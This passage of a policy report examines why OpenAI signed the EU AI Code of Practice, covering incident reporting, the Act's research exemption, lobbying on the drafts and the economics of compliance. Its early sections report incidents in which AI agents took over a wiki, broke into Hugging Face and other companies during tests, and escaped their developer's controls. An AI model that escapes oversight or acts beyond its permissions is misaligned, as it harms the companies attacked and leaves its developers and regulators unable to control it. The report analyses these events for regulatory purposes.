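| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirms the wiki incident |
| 7 September | The Next Web relays the Commission's confirmation of a report on the wiki |
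| 11 September | Researchers disclose the RubyGems incident |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes more cases of misalignment and a framework for reporting them faster |
| 18 September | Euractiv publishes the Commission's statement on RubyGems |

Reuters and Euractiv disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. In its September article, Euractiv says that OpenAI did not, and links to its earlier coverage of the Commission's warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". Regnier used those words in the remarks that Reuters took as confirmation of a report. Reuters is probably right that OpenAI sent something, because it attributes the confirmation to a named official, while Euractiv mentions the missing report only in passing. OpenAI may have sent a document that only one of the outlets counted as an incident report.

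The code gives a company 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to property, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. According to The Next Web, Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before they confirmed it. If the incident was reportable, OpenAI probably missed the deadline, unless it filed the report well before its public statement.

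Whether OpenAI missed a reporting deadline over RubyGems depends on when it learned what its agents had done. If it first heard from the researchers on 11 September, a report on a cybersecurity breach was due by 16 September and was already overdue when the Commission spoke to Euractiv. A report on harm to property was not due until 26 September. If OpenAI knew in May, both deadlines had passed long before. Euractiv's headline says that OpenAI failed to report the incident as EU rules require, but Euractiv acknowledges in the article that the law is unclear about how grave an incident must be before it has to be reported.

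### When is an incident serious?

Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident by the harm that results, such as a death or serious damage to property, and does not mention hacking. The code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so a company that signed it has less room than Meta to argue that a break-in without physical damage does not have to be reported.

The Hugging Face incident is the easiest of the three to classify. OpenAI treated it as reportable, and Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was, but that future incidents may not be.

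OpenAI has a better case on the other two. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything from the wiki or caused measurable damage, and OpenAI says the RubyGems agents did nothing harmful. The legislators limited the reporting duty to "serious" incidents. If companies had to report every strange action by an agent, a small regulator could miss the dangerous ones. The Next Web observes that unintended behaviour without concrete consequences has no obvious reporting deadline.

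The argument for a wider reading is that the reports are meant to warn the AI Office before something worse happens. If agents coordinate on someone else's website for two months and their developer doesn't stop them, that is evidence of a loss of control, one of the code's four named risks. Signatories have also promised to read the code in light of its purpose. A company that reports only successful break-ins follows the wording of the duty but gives the regulator little warning.

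Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty fairly narrowly. A narrow reading is defensible for RubyGems if OpenAI's account is true. It is harder to defend for the wiki, because taking over someone else's site is at least arguably harm to property. If OpenAI did report the wiki incident, it applied the duty less narrowly than Euractiv supposed.

### Does the research exemption apply?

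The second dispute is whether the Act covers these events at all. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic as a test of the Act. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, some lawyers say this means the law does not cover testing.

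The main support for that view is OpenAI's statement that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model it had never released. Providers must report incidents, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. On this reading, an escape during a laboratory test of an unreleased model is a matter for criminal law or a lawsuit by the victim, not for the AI Office.

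There are several arguments on the other side:

- **A released model took part.** OpenAI said that two models were involved, according to The Next Web, and one of them was its flagship, Sol. People outside OpenAI were already using Sol that month. The exemption covers only activity before release, so it does not obviously protect a later test of a model that is already on sale.
- **The exemption has a limit.** It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that attacks a working company is plainly operating in the real world. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose. Nobody planned the attack on Hugging Face.
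- **The Act already applies before release.** The duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk can arise while the model is still in training. The legislators evidently did not intend unreleased models to be invisible to the regulator.
- **The result would be perverse.** A company could avoid reporting the behaviour of its most dangerous models by keeping them in-house.

The first of these arguments is the strongest, because it relies on the wording of the exemption and on a fact OpenAI disclosed. It would not help the Commission in a case involving only an unreleased model. Bastians and Herbosch may be right that the next incident will escape the duty. By early September, neither OpenAI nor the Commission had publicly said whether the same argument applied to the agents involved with the wiki.

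OpenAI would find the exemption awkward to use because its own framework covers some internal use of models, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI's definition of loss of control also includes a model that evades its developer's controls. The framework does not bind a court, and OpenAI probably included internal use because of SB 53. But to use the exemption, the company would have to argue that an event its framework treats as a systemic risk was outside the AI Office's authority. It has so far avoided making that argument by reporting the Hugging Face break-in.

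Even if its defence succeeded, OpenAI would still have to cover loss of control in its next Model Report, and it could hardly do that honestly without taking the escape into account.

### Anthropic's record

Anthropic, which also signed the whole code, disclosed a similar incident on 30 July 2026. Some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Like OpenAI, Anthropic briefed the Commission before telling the public.

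Anthropic's documents are no better than OpenAI's. AIAL's index lists nine training summaries from Anthropic, two more than from OpenAI, but it also lists six Claude models without one, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

OpenAI and Anthropic differed more over access to their models. In May 2026, Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* quoted Regnier as welcoming OpenAI's offer to let the Commission examine a new model. He said that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not got as far as discussing access. The Commission wanted to see Claude Mythos, and IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Regnier promised to obtain access to it, if needed, once the enforcement powers began. Both companies had signed the same code, so the signature does not explain the difference, and both still faced questions after the incidents.

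### What the AI Office has asked, and who reads the answers

The AI Office titled its first formal requests, dated 24 August, "Simple request for information". Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. According to Constantin, Virkkunen said in October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

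It is unclear whether OpenAI was among the first recipients. According to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, the Commission confirmed it was in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity risks but did not say whether either was on its list of more than 30 companies.

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems that were out of control. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The formal requests exposed OpenAI to fines for incomplete answers.

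The Commission sent another round of questions in November, more than three months after OpenAI's first disclosure. According to Uuk's summary, it was still asking how many incidents there had been, as well as where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

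The AI Office has few people to check the answers. In late July, the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff, according to The Next Web, about a seventh of the number at the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute a year earlier. On 18 May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups had warned the European Commission that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. The Office has since gained a lead scientific adviser, Professor Abate, who, according to the Commission, researches the safety, verification and control of AI systems.

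More staff would not solve the whole problem, because the reporting system works only if a company notices what its models have done and recognises it as serious. Outside researchers uncovered both the wiki and the RubyGems incidents. In November, three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote in an open letter, described by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results. They also asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

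On 6 December 2026, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month over the attacks on Hugging Face and three other firms. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. If it fined OpenAI over the break-in, it would have to take a position on the research exemption, and OpenAI could then challenge that position in the Court of Justice.

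## Signing as cooperation with policy institutions

OpenAI's recent trouble with the AI Office doesn't establish why it signed, because a company can join a code to help a regulator and later fall short of what it promised. Almost any contact with officials could be called cooperation, so the word is used more narrowly here. A company cooperates with a public body when it accepts a burden or constraint that the law does not impose, and does so to help that body do its work.

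Publishing a summary of training data is not cooperation, even if OpenAI does it willingly, because Article 53 requires it. Lobbying is not cooperation either, because a lobbyist gives officials information in order to change what they decide. A company that cooperates gives something up, but cooperation and lobbying can look identical from the outside because they involve the same meetings and often the same documents. On its public policy page, OpenAI describes its direct lobbying as providing policymakers with "insight into AI and its societal impacts", which would describe cooperation equally well.

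Lobbyists can also ask for more oversight. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary declares its aims in the German parliament's lobby register. *Wettbewerbsfähige Umsetzung des EU AI Acts in Deutschland* (Lobbyregister, 2024) calls for innovative and competitive AI regulation. *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (Lobbyregister, 2026) supports a German AI safety institute and offers the company's experience from abroad. Such an institute might well help the German government, but asking for one requires almost nothing of OpenAI until the institute exists and wants to test its models.

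The definition depends on motive, which outsiders cannot observe. The best evidence they can use instead is whether OpenAI accepted terms it had reason to dislike and kept to them while nobody could force it to.

### The Charter clause

In its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI promised to "actively cooperate with other research and policy institutions". Clark (2018), testifying to the US House of Representatives for OpenAI that April, described the Charter as governing how the organisation approaches its mission. He also called for strong channels of dialogue between policymakers and researchers.

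The Charter's clause on cooperating with policy institutions could bear on OpenAI's decision to sign, because the AI Office is arguably such an institution and the code turns a general law into working methods for testing and reporting. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it expected to publish less of its AI research over time, and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Helping to write a code and then following it would fit that plan.

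But the clause is weak evidence. The word "other" suggests that OpenAI was thinking of organisations like itself, which did research and took part in policy debates, more than of a regulator with the power to fine it. The clause also sets no minimum level of cooperation, so OpenAI could have refused to sign, kept talking to the AI Office and still claimed to honour the Charter.

OpenAI's update to its *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024) explains the decision to sign as "a concrete step in our broader compliance plan" and does not mention the Charter. OpenAI issued new guiding principles in 2026, which index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* compares with the Charter, but they came too late to influence the 2025 decision.

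### The argument for cooperation

The case that OpenAI signed in order to cooperate has four premises:

1. The code was voluntary, so OpenAI did something the law did not require.
2. OpenAI helped to draft the code, and so put work into the regulator's project.
3. By signing, OpenAI gave the AI Office more than the law alone would have given it.
4. OpenAI had made similar pledges to public bodies before, so signing fits an established habit.

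If all four are true, cooperation would be a reasonable explanation, though OpenAI could also have had other motives. Each of the four is at least partly true.

### A voluntary code and binding duties

Signing was voluntary, but Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) object in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Act also binds companies that don't sign the code. The Act therefore already required most of what OpenAI agreed to do in July 2025, and only the measures that go further than the Act can count as cooperation.

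Industry's complaints about the drafts help to identify those measures. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper, argued that compulsory external assessment exceeds the Act, because Recital 114 in the Act's preamble lets a provider choose between internal and external testing. If that is right, every company that signed accepted a constraint the law does not impose. Meta's complaint that the code overreaches and the claim that OpenAI's signature was cooperative therefore both depend on the code going beyond the Act, and anyone who dismisses the complaint entirely has little basis for crediting OpenAI with cooperation.

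So the first premise holds for a few measures, the most important of which is outside evaluation. It is unclear how much credit OpenAI deserves for outside evaluation, since it says in its published framework only that it "may" seek evaluators' input.

### OpenAI's lobbying on the AI Act

OpenAI was involved with the EU's rules well before the code, at first through lobbying. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, described this lobbying for Time magazine using documents he obtained through freedom of information requests.

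In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels. According to the Commission's record, they wanted to know how they could help, and they worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", a category with strict requirements. In a seven-page white paper sent to officials that September, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system by itself, though customers could use it in high-risk ways.

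In the paper, OpenAI asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if it generated text or images that people could mistake for human work. It asked for exceptions in education and employment, so that a tool for drafting exam questions or job descriptions would not count as high-risk. It also asked to be able to update a system for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.

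OpenAI got much of this in the version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023. Lawmakers had dropped the amendment and added an exemption that Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, thought closely matched what OpenAI wanted. Parliament also created a separate category for powerful general models, with fewer requirements, which OpenAI told Time it had supported. It is unclear how much OpenAI influenced the result, since Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes.

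In May 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company could "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. Few companies could have made a more effective threat that spring, and officials could hear the remark as one, although it was literally a conditional statement about feasibility. Altman soon retreated, saying that OpenAI had no plans to leave and intended to cooperate with the EU.

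OpenAI told Time that it wrote the white paper at the request of European policymakers and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. This may be true, but along with the information officials asked for, OpenAI supplied a list of changes that would reduce its own burden.

Leufer was more sharply critical, saying that OpenAI boasted about its safety work but refused as soon as anyone proposed making that work a regulatory minimum. That criticism fitted less well in 2025, when the code's safety chapter turned much of the industry's existing practice into a minimum and OpenAI accepted it within a day. But the Act was already law, so refusing the code would not have freed OpenAI from the underlying legal duties.

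### Model providers' access to the drafters

OpenAI says that it took part in drafting the code and that its safety work informed "a workable Code of Practice based on industry best practices". Taking part is cooperation if it helps the drafters write better rules, but lobbying if the aim is to get weaker ones.

The most detailed criticism of the process comes from two campaign groups that oppose corporate influence, Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart LobbyControl. The groups interviewed participants and read confidential lobbying papers for *Coded for Privileged Access*, which Corporate Europe Observatory published on 30 April 2025. They found that model providers could attend dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. OpenAI was on the reported list of invited companies, almost half of which were American.

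About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops, and participants said the organisers did not share the minutes, despite committing to do so. At the larger meetings, people submitted questions beforehand through an app and voted on them. They could not unmute themselves and could respond to speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to one participant, the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

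Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. This was true, but developers had seats in small workshops, so they needed numbers less than organisations that shared a video call with several hundred others.

Some of the imbalance came from the AI Act itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act gives model providers a leading role in drafting the code and everyone else a supporting one. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society at all.

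Nemitz, a former director at the Commission, and Oueslati wrote in June 2025 that a small number of leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. They did not name the companies. The law doesn't explain this reported access late in the drafting.

The campaigners also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. One of them, the French firm Wavestone, had worked with Microsoft and Google, and another, the think tank CEPS, had several large technology companies as paying members. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties were not illegal and were not automatically a conflict of interest, but could be a political problem. According to insiders,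 the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments used in the drafting. This gave them some influence over what the drafters read, but nobody has traced a change in the code to them.

### What changed between the drafts

Three industry papers in the German lobby register show what some providers wanted. None names the companies behind it, so they are evidence about the industry and not about OpenAI in particular.

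| Provision in the drafts | What industry papers asked for | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination as a risk every company must assess | Take it off the compulsory list | Not named, though companies must consider risks to fundamental rights |
| Early assessment of each model, soon after notifying the Commission | Remove it | Removed |
| Check every six months on whether a company follows its own framework | Remove it, or at least make it yearly | Yearly |
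| Outside evaluation | Make it optional | Required by default, with exceptions |
| Harmful manipulation as a named risk | Make it optional | Kept |

The first two drafts of the Code treated large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. In *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of providers asked the drafters to remove it, arguing that discrimination depends heavily on how a model is deployed and is therefore hard to measure in the model itself. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft had made the same request in identical wording. The third draft moved discrimination to a list of risks for "potential consideration". Torchio and Goodger associate this change with the second draft, but the providers are unlikely to have asked the drafters to remove a risk that was already optional.

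The providers were answering an open question from the experts leading the drafting, who had evidently been unsure about discrimination themselves. The technical argument also has some merit. A model that summarises job applications may do no harm until an employer uses the summaries to reject people. But if the summaries are biased because of the training data, that bias can reach every employer that uses the model, and only the developer can correct it at the source.

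On 25 March 2025, lawmakers who had negotiated the Act protested in a letter that called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow the law through a code. *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) reproduces the letter in full. Marietje Schaake, one of the drafting experts, responded favourably to their suggestions on the law's scope. By July, the providers had lost about half of what they had won in March. The final text dropped the optional list, so a company has to consider risks to fundamental rights again, but it still doesn't name discrimination, which Torchio and Goodger want the next revision to add.

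The early assessment matters more for cooperation because it was meant to inform the AI Office. The third draft would have given a provider four weeks after notifying the Commission of a model to submit forecasts of what the model could do and the risks it might pose, along with plans for dealing with those risks. For the hypothetical model Heron, the deadline would have been 30 March. Under the final code, its developer can wait until the release on 1 September to report on Heron itself.

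The industry paper on the third draft called the assessment premature because training would often still be under way, so the Office would get an incomplete and misleading picture. It also objected that engineers would have to write the assessment when they could be testing the model. Torchio and Goodger argue instead that regulators may learn of a dangerous capability too late if the full report arrives only at release. An early forecast would probably have been wrong in places, but a regulator with few staff could still have used it to decide which models to watch.

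Industry lost the argument over outside evaluation, even though *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* and the other two papers all opposed the drafters' approach. It also lost the argument over harmful manipulation, but OpenAI still signed, accepting a constraint it had recently removed from its own framework. This supports the view that signing was cooperative, though the evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had since published measurable risk levels for harmful manipulation.

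### Why the drafters needed the companies

The defence of industry's role begins with gaps in the law. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that lawmakers introduced general-purpose AI late in the negotiations and left the rules for it underspecified. Somebody had to work out what a developer can measure and when, and the companies had much of that knowledge.

Some of the providers' comments were useful in this way, because they raised problems that an official without experience of training large models could easily have missed. They warned that there was no agreed method for reporting a model's energy use, and that disclosing the location of data centres could help attackers. They also suggested size bands in place of exact parameter counts, which the drafters adopted for disclosures to everyone except the AI Office.

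The drafters also needed companies to sign. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources" without signatures, and that the drafters therefore wanted to give companies just enough to get them to sign. The AI Office would have learned little about the most capable models from a stricter code that only a few small developers followed.

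This defence justifies involving the companies, but not withholding the minutes from everyone else or showing a late draft to a few firms. The drafters could have benefited from industry's knowledge without doing either. Torchio and Goodger consider the final code an acceptable compromise and think the Commission mostly managed the process well, but say that its declining openness and its concessions to industry put the code's aims at risk.

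OpenAI's part in the drafting is hardly any evidence of its motive either way, because a company would have attended the workshops whether it wanted to help or wanted weaker rules. OpenAI's comments on the drafts would show which it wanted, if OpenAI or the Commission published them.

### What the AI Office gained

The third premise is the strongest. Signatories promised to send the AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports without waiting for a request, and for the first year the office could not force other companies to provide such documents.

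Whether OpenAI delivered them on time is confidential, though its late training summaries are not encouraging.

OpenAI's offer in May 2026 to let the Commission examine a new model fits the definition of cooperation better than the signature does, because the AI Office could not yet demand access. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be helpful. Its *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes a programme, launched the same month, to equip European cybersecurity agencies, private companies and operators of critical infrastructure with its most advanced models for cyber defence.

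The Commission also gained politically. In *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) called the signatures of all major providers an important step in implementing the Act. OpenAI announced its decision when it was still unclear how many large American companies would follow, and it now describes itself as the first US company to sign. This claim cannot be confirmed from the Commission's list, which is undated, but an early commitment from the maker of ChatGPT was useful to officials who had to defend the code.

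Nemitz and Oueslati argue that once officials treated signatures as the measure of the code's success, companies could threaten not to sign in order to weaken the text. Meta's chief lobbyist said early on that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google publicly cast doubt on whether it would sign. OpenAI is not on record as making such a threat over the code, which counts modestly in its favour, though it could benefit from concessions that other companies had won.

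### OpenAI's earlier pledges

OpenAI had made voluntary commitments to governments before. At the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it and other developers agreed to work with governments on testing new models before and after release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it and 15 other companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its severe risks below thresholds they had set.

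On 25 September 2024, OpenAI signed the EU AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges for companies preparing for the Act. It made three commitments:

- to adopt a strategy for governing AI and work towards complying with the Act;
- to identify, as far as feasible, which of its systems might be used in high-risk areas;
- to improve its staff's understanding of AI.

OpenAI has also answered the questionnaire for a reporting scheme that the G7 started and the OECD runs. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes how the company uses scorecards to assess risks at different stages of development.

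These pledges show that OpenAI readily joins voluntary schemes, but they are weaker evidence that it accepts extra burdens. It had already published a safety framework when it promised one in Seoul, and much of the AI Pact amounts to preparing early for legal duties. Government testing is the exception, because it gives officials access to models and can turn up unwelcome results. OpenAI says it has continued to work with the American and British government testers.

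The pledges are also poor predictors of who would sign the code. Meta made the same promises in Seoul and then refused to sign the code, and xAI, another of the 16 Seoul signatories, signed only one chapter. The Seoul commitments carried no penalties, whereas the AI Office can use a company's promises under the code as a checklist when it enforces the EU AI Act. OpenAI's record made it more likely to sign but did not guarantee that it would.

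### The 2026 code on labelling AI-generated content

OpenAI took a similar approach to the EU's next AI code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. The code sets out how companies can comply with Article 50 of the Act, which requires them to mark or label certain AI-made content. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers*, the second draft, published on 5 March 2026, relaxed providers' duties.

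OpenAI announced its support for the labelling code on 11 June 2026, the day the Commission published the final text. *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) says that OpenAI contributed to the drafting alongside hundreds of others, and links its support to its signature of the general-purpose code a year earlier. OpenAI also asked for flexibility, because people can remove labels and watermarks can degrade. By the end of July, it was referring to its "commitments" under the labelling code.

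This makes the 2025 signature look less like an isolated decision, but it adds little evidence that OpenAI will accept burdens to help regulators, because OpenAI had been attaching origin information to its images since 2024 and already used watermarks and offered a public tool for checking them. Meta, which had refused to sign the general-purpose code, signed this one too.

OpenAI had also favoured labelling in its 2022 white paper, where it argued that lawmakers did not need to classify systems like its own as high-risk because the Act's rules on labelling AI-generated content would be enough. Four years later, it supported the kind of rule it had asked for. Text will be harder to label than images. OpenAI says it is working to extend its measures to text as standards and tools mature, but it has given no date.

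## Signing as a compliance strategy for the European market

OpenAI had to obey the AI Act whether or not it signed the code in 2025. It may have signed because this was the cheapest and safest way to show compliance, which is a simpler explanation than a wish to cooperate. A company with this motive would choose another way to show compliance if it cost less.

OpenAI came close to giving this reason itself when it called the decision to sign part of its compliance plan. The reason is easier to believe because companies tend to offer more flattering ones.

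Access to the European market can explain OpenAI's decision only if Europe is a large market for the company and the AI Act binds it whether or not it signs the code. These two conditions would explain why OpenAI complies with the Act, but not why it signed, because companies that don't sign can also sell in Europe. The signature makes sense only if signatories also get lighter supervision and OpenAI had already done most of the work the code requires. The Act's duties do bind every provider, so the explanation depends on whether the other three conditions hold.

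### How much Europe is worth to OpenAI

In its July 2025 announcement, OpenAI said, without giving figures, that the EU's member states were "amongst our top markets globally" for subscribers, API developers and business customers.

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish the size of their EU audience, and these disclosures provide the best count of OpenAI's users there. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reports the latest figure available when OpenAI signed, about 41.3 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to March 2025. The figure had been 11.2 million a few months earlier. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists an average of 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026. These counts cover only the search feature, so ChatGPT's whole audience is presumably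 larger.

Far fewer Europeans pay for ChatGPT than use it. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘flatlining’ subs in Europe*, reported on Deutsche Bank payment data from the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy and Spain. More Europeans were paying for ChatGPT than for Disney Plus, but spending on the subscriptions had not grown for four months. The Decoder's *ChatGPT paid subscriptions reportedly stall in Europe* dates the start of the stall to May 2025, two months before OpenAI announced that it would sign the code. With consumer subscriptions flat, business and government customers probably mattered more to OpenAI's growth in Europe.

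OpenAI was gaining business customers in Europe. Tech.eu's *UK and Germany among countries with highest ChatGPT enterprise customers, says OpenAI* (2025) reports that the two countries were among the largest markets for ChatGPT's business version outside the United States, and that France and the Netherlands were growing strongly. OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0* (2026) names the Spanish bank BBVA, the Danish drug company Lundbeck and Deutsche Telekom among its customers. Such companies are strictly regulated, so they have good reason to ask a supplier for evidence that it follows the law.

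OpenAI does not publish its European revenue, and its Irish subsidiary's accounts do not show it. In its *Abridged Financial Statements* for 2024, OpenAI Ireland says that it acts as an agent in contracts with customers and records only its net share of what they pay. It also earns fees from its American parent.

A rough estimate of OpenAI's EU revenue has to start from user numbers. The five countries in Deutsche Bank's data have about 15% of ChatGPT's users, but that includes the United Kingdom, which is outside the EU. Separate figures from the analytics company Similarweb put the UK's share at about 4%. The other 23 member states would add several points. Europeans can also afford subscriptions more easily than users in many other countries. It therefore seems plausible that the EU provides 10% to 20% of OpenAI's revenue, though the true share could be outside that range.

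### The maximum fine and the cost of compliance

Zitron, who saw audited financial documents, reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion. At 3% of turnover, the highest fine the Commission could impose in 2026 is about $392 million. On 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion, it would have been $111 million, so the maximum fine more than tripled in a year. Both figures assume that the Commission would count the whole group's revenue, not just the Irish subsidiary's.

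A fine imposed in 2027 would depend on 2026 revenue, which is harder to estimate. Sacra's *OpenAI* gives $5.7 billion for the first quarter and $6.7 billion for the second. If revenue stayed at the second-quarter level for the rest of the year, the annual total would be $25.8 billion and the maximum fine about $770 million. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that revenue was running at roughly $50 billion a year at the end of November. If revenue ran at that rate for the whole second half, the maximum fine would be about $1.1 billion.

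Even the $50 billion figure is uncertain. Two months earlier, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had reported annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion. Companies typically calculate such figures by projecting a short period's sales over a full year, but OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own. The audited figure for 2025 is a safer basis for comparison.

OpenAI has not published its compliance costs. If it needs 40 full-time staff at $600,000 each, including shares, they would cost $24 million a year. Outside evaluation of four major models might add $8 million, and lawyers, audits and record-keeping another $8 million, for a total of $40 million. All of these inputs are assumed. The total equals about 2.5% of the $1.57 billion that OpenAI spent on general and administrative costs in 2025.

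| Quantity, per year | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue in 2025 | $13.07 billion | Audited |
| Maximum fine on that revenue | $392 million | Calculated at 3% |
| EU revenue in 2025 | $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion | Estimate, 10% to 20% of the total |
| Cost of following the Act and the code | $40 million | Estimate from assumed staff and fees |
| Net cost of signing, compared with complying outside the code | $6 million | Estimate, explained below |

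Leaving the EU would have cost OpenAI far more than complying. In 2025, OpenAI kept about 43 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of providing its services. At that margin, its EU sales would have produced a gross profit of between $560 million and $1.1 billion, at least fourteen times the assumed cost of compliance. Even if compliance cost three times as much, staying would still be much more profitable than leaving. These figures make Altman's 2023 remark about ceasing to operate in Europe look less like a plan.

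The choice between signing and complying outside the code is much closer. OpenAI would have to pay most of the $40 million either way, because the Act itself requires testing, documentation and incident reports. If the code's additional measures, mainly outside evaluation, account for $10 million of the total, and a company that did not sign would spend $4 million on a gap analysis and on answering more questions from the AI Office, signing would cost a net $6 million a year.

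Fear of fines probably doesn't justify the cost of signing. For a fine of $100 million, about a quarter of the maximum, signing would have to lower the yearly chance of a fine by 6 percentage points to pay for itself. The chance may not have been that high even without signing. Christoph points out that when the Commission began to enforce the Digital Services Act, it opened proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year.

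Additional sales are a better reason to sign. At OpenAI's 2025 margin, $14 million in additional sales would cover the $6 million extra cost of signing. That is about 0.7% of its EU revenue, using the midpoint of the estimated range, and a few large corporate contracts could provide it. If signing cost $30 million more than the alternative, OpenAI would need about $70 million in additional sales, or 3.6% of EU revenue, and the case for signing would be doubtful.

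### What OpenAI got for signing

Soder and Prović valued the code as a guide to how the Commission would probably interpret the Act. But non-signatories such as Meta can learn as much from it as OpenAI can. Only signatories get simpler supervision, and the value of that depends on whether the AI Office asks them fewer questions.

OpenAI had a further reason to want good relations with the Commission, because it could expect to deal with it under a second law, the Digital Services Act. In early 2025, ChatGPT search was just short of the 45 million monthly users at which that law's strictest duties begin, and its audience was growing fast. The Commission enforces those duties too, and Christoph gives the maximum fine as 6% of turnover, twice the AI Act's.

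Signing the code did not exempt OpenAI from the Digital Services Act. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing risks to elections, minors and users' mental health.

OpenAI had done some of the compliance work before it signed. Soder and Prović describe the safety chapter as mirroring policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had already written. OpenAI's main gaps were in copyright, reporting to authorities and manipulation.

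### The business plans in the announcement

OpenAI used its post about the code to launch a European version of OpenAI for Countries, its programme for governments that want data centres, training and other AI projects. It wrote that it would use the code "as a springboard" for a campaign to build AI infrastructure in Europe. By January 2026, the blueprint listed work under way in several countries.

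| Plan in July 2025 | Progress |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT in schools, starting with Estonia | About 20,000 Estonian students and 3,000 teachers got access from September 2025; Greece had a pilot by January 2026 |
| Data centres, including bids to join the EU's "AI gigafactories" | Projects in Germany and Norway; no gigafactory bid among the work listed in the blueprint's foreword |
| Partnerships with governments | Education, start-up and skills projects in countries including Greece, Ireland and Slovakia |
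| National funds for AI start-ups | Support for start-ups, but no national fund in the same list |

The school programme is the clearest success, though OpenAI was already working with Estonia's government before it announced it would sign. Norway is outside the EU. The gigafactories are large computing centres that the EU wants consortiums to build. OpenAI had submitted only expressions of interest, which it described as early-stage.

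OpenAI has since expanded its European business. In January 2026, it announced training, supported by Booking.com, for 20,000 small and medium-sized companies in six countries. In *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), OpenAI announced that advertising would reach 31 European countries that August, on its free and cheapest paid plans. The ads let OpenAI earn money from Europeans who don't subscribe.

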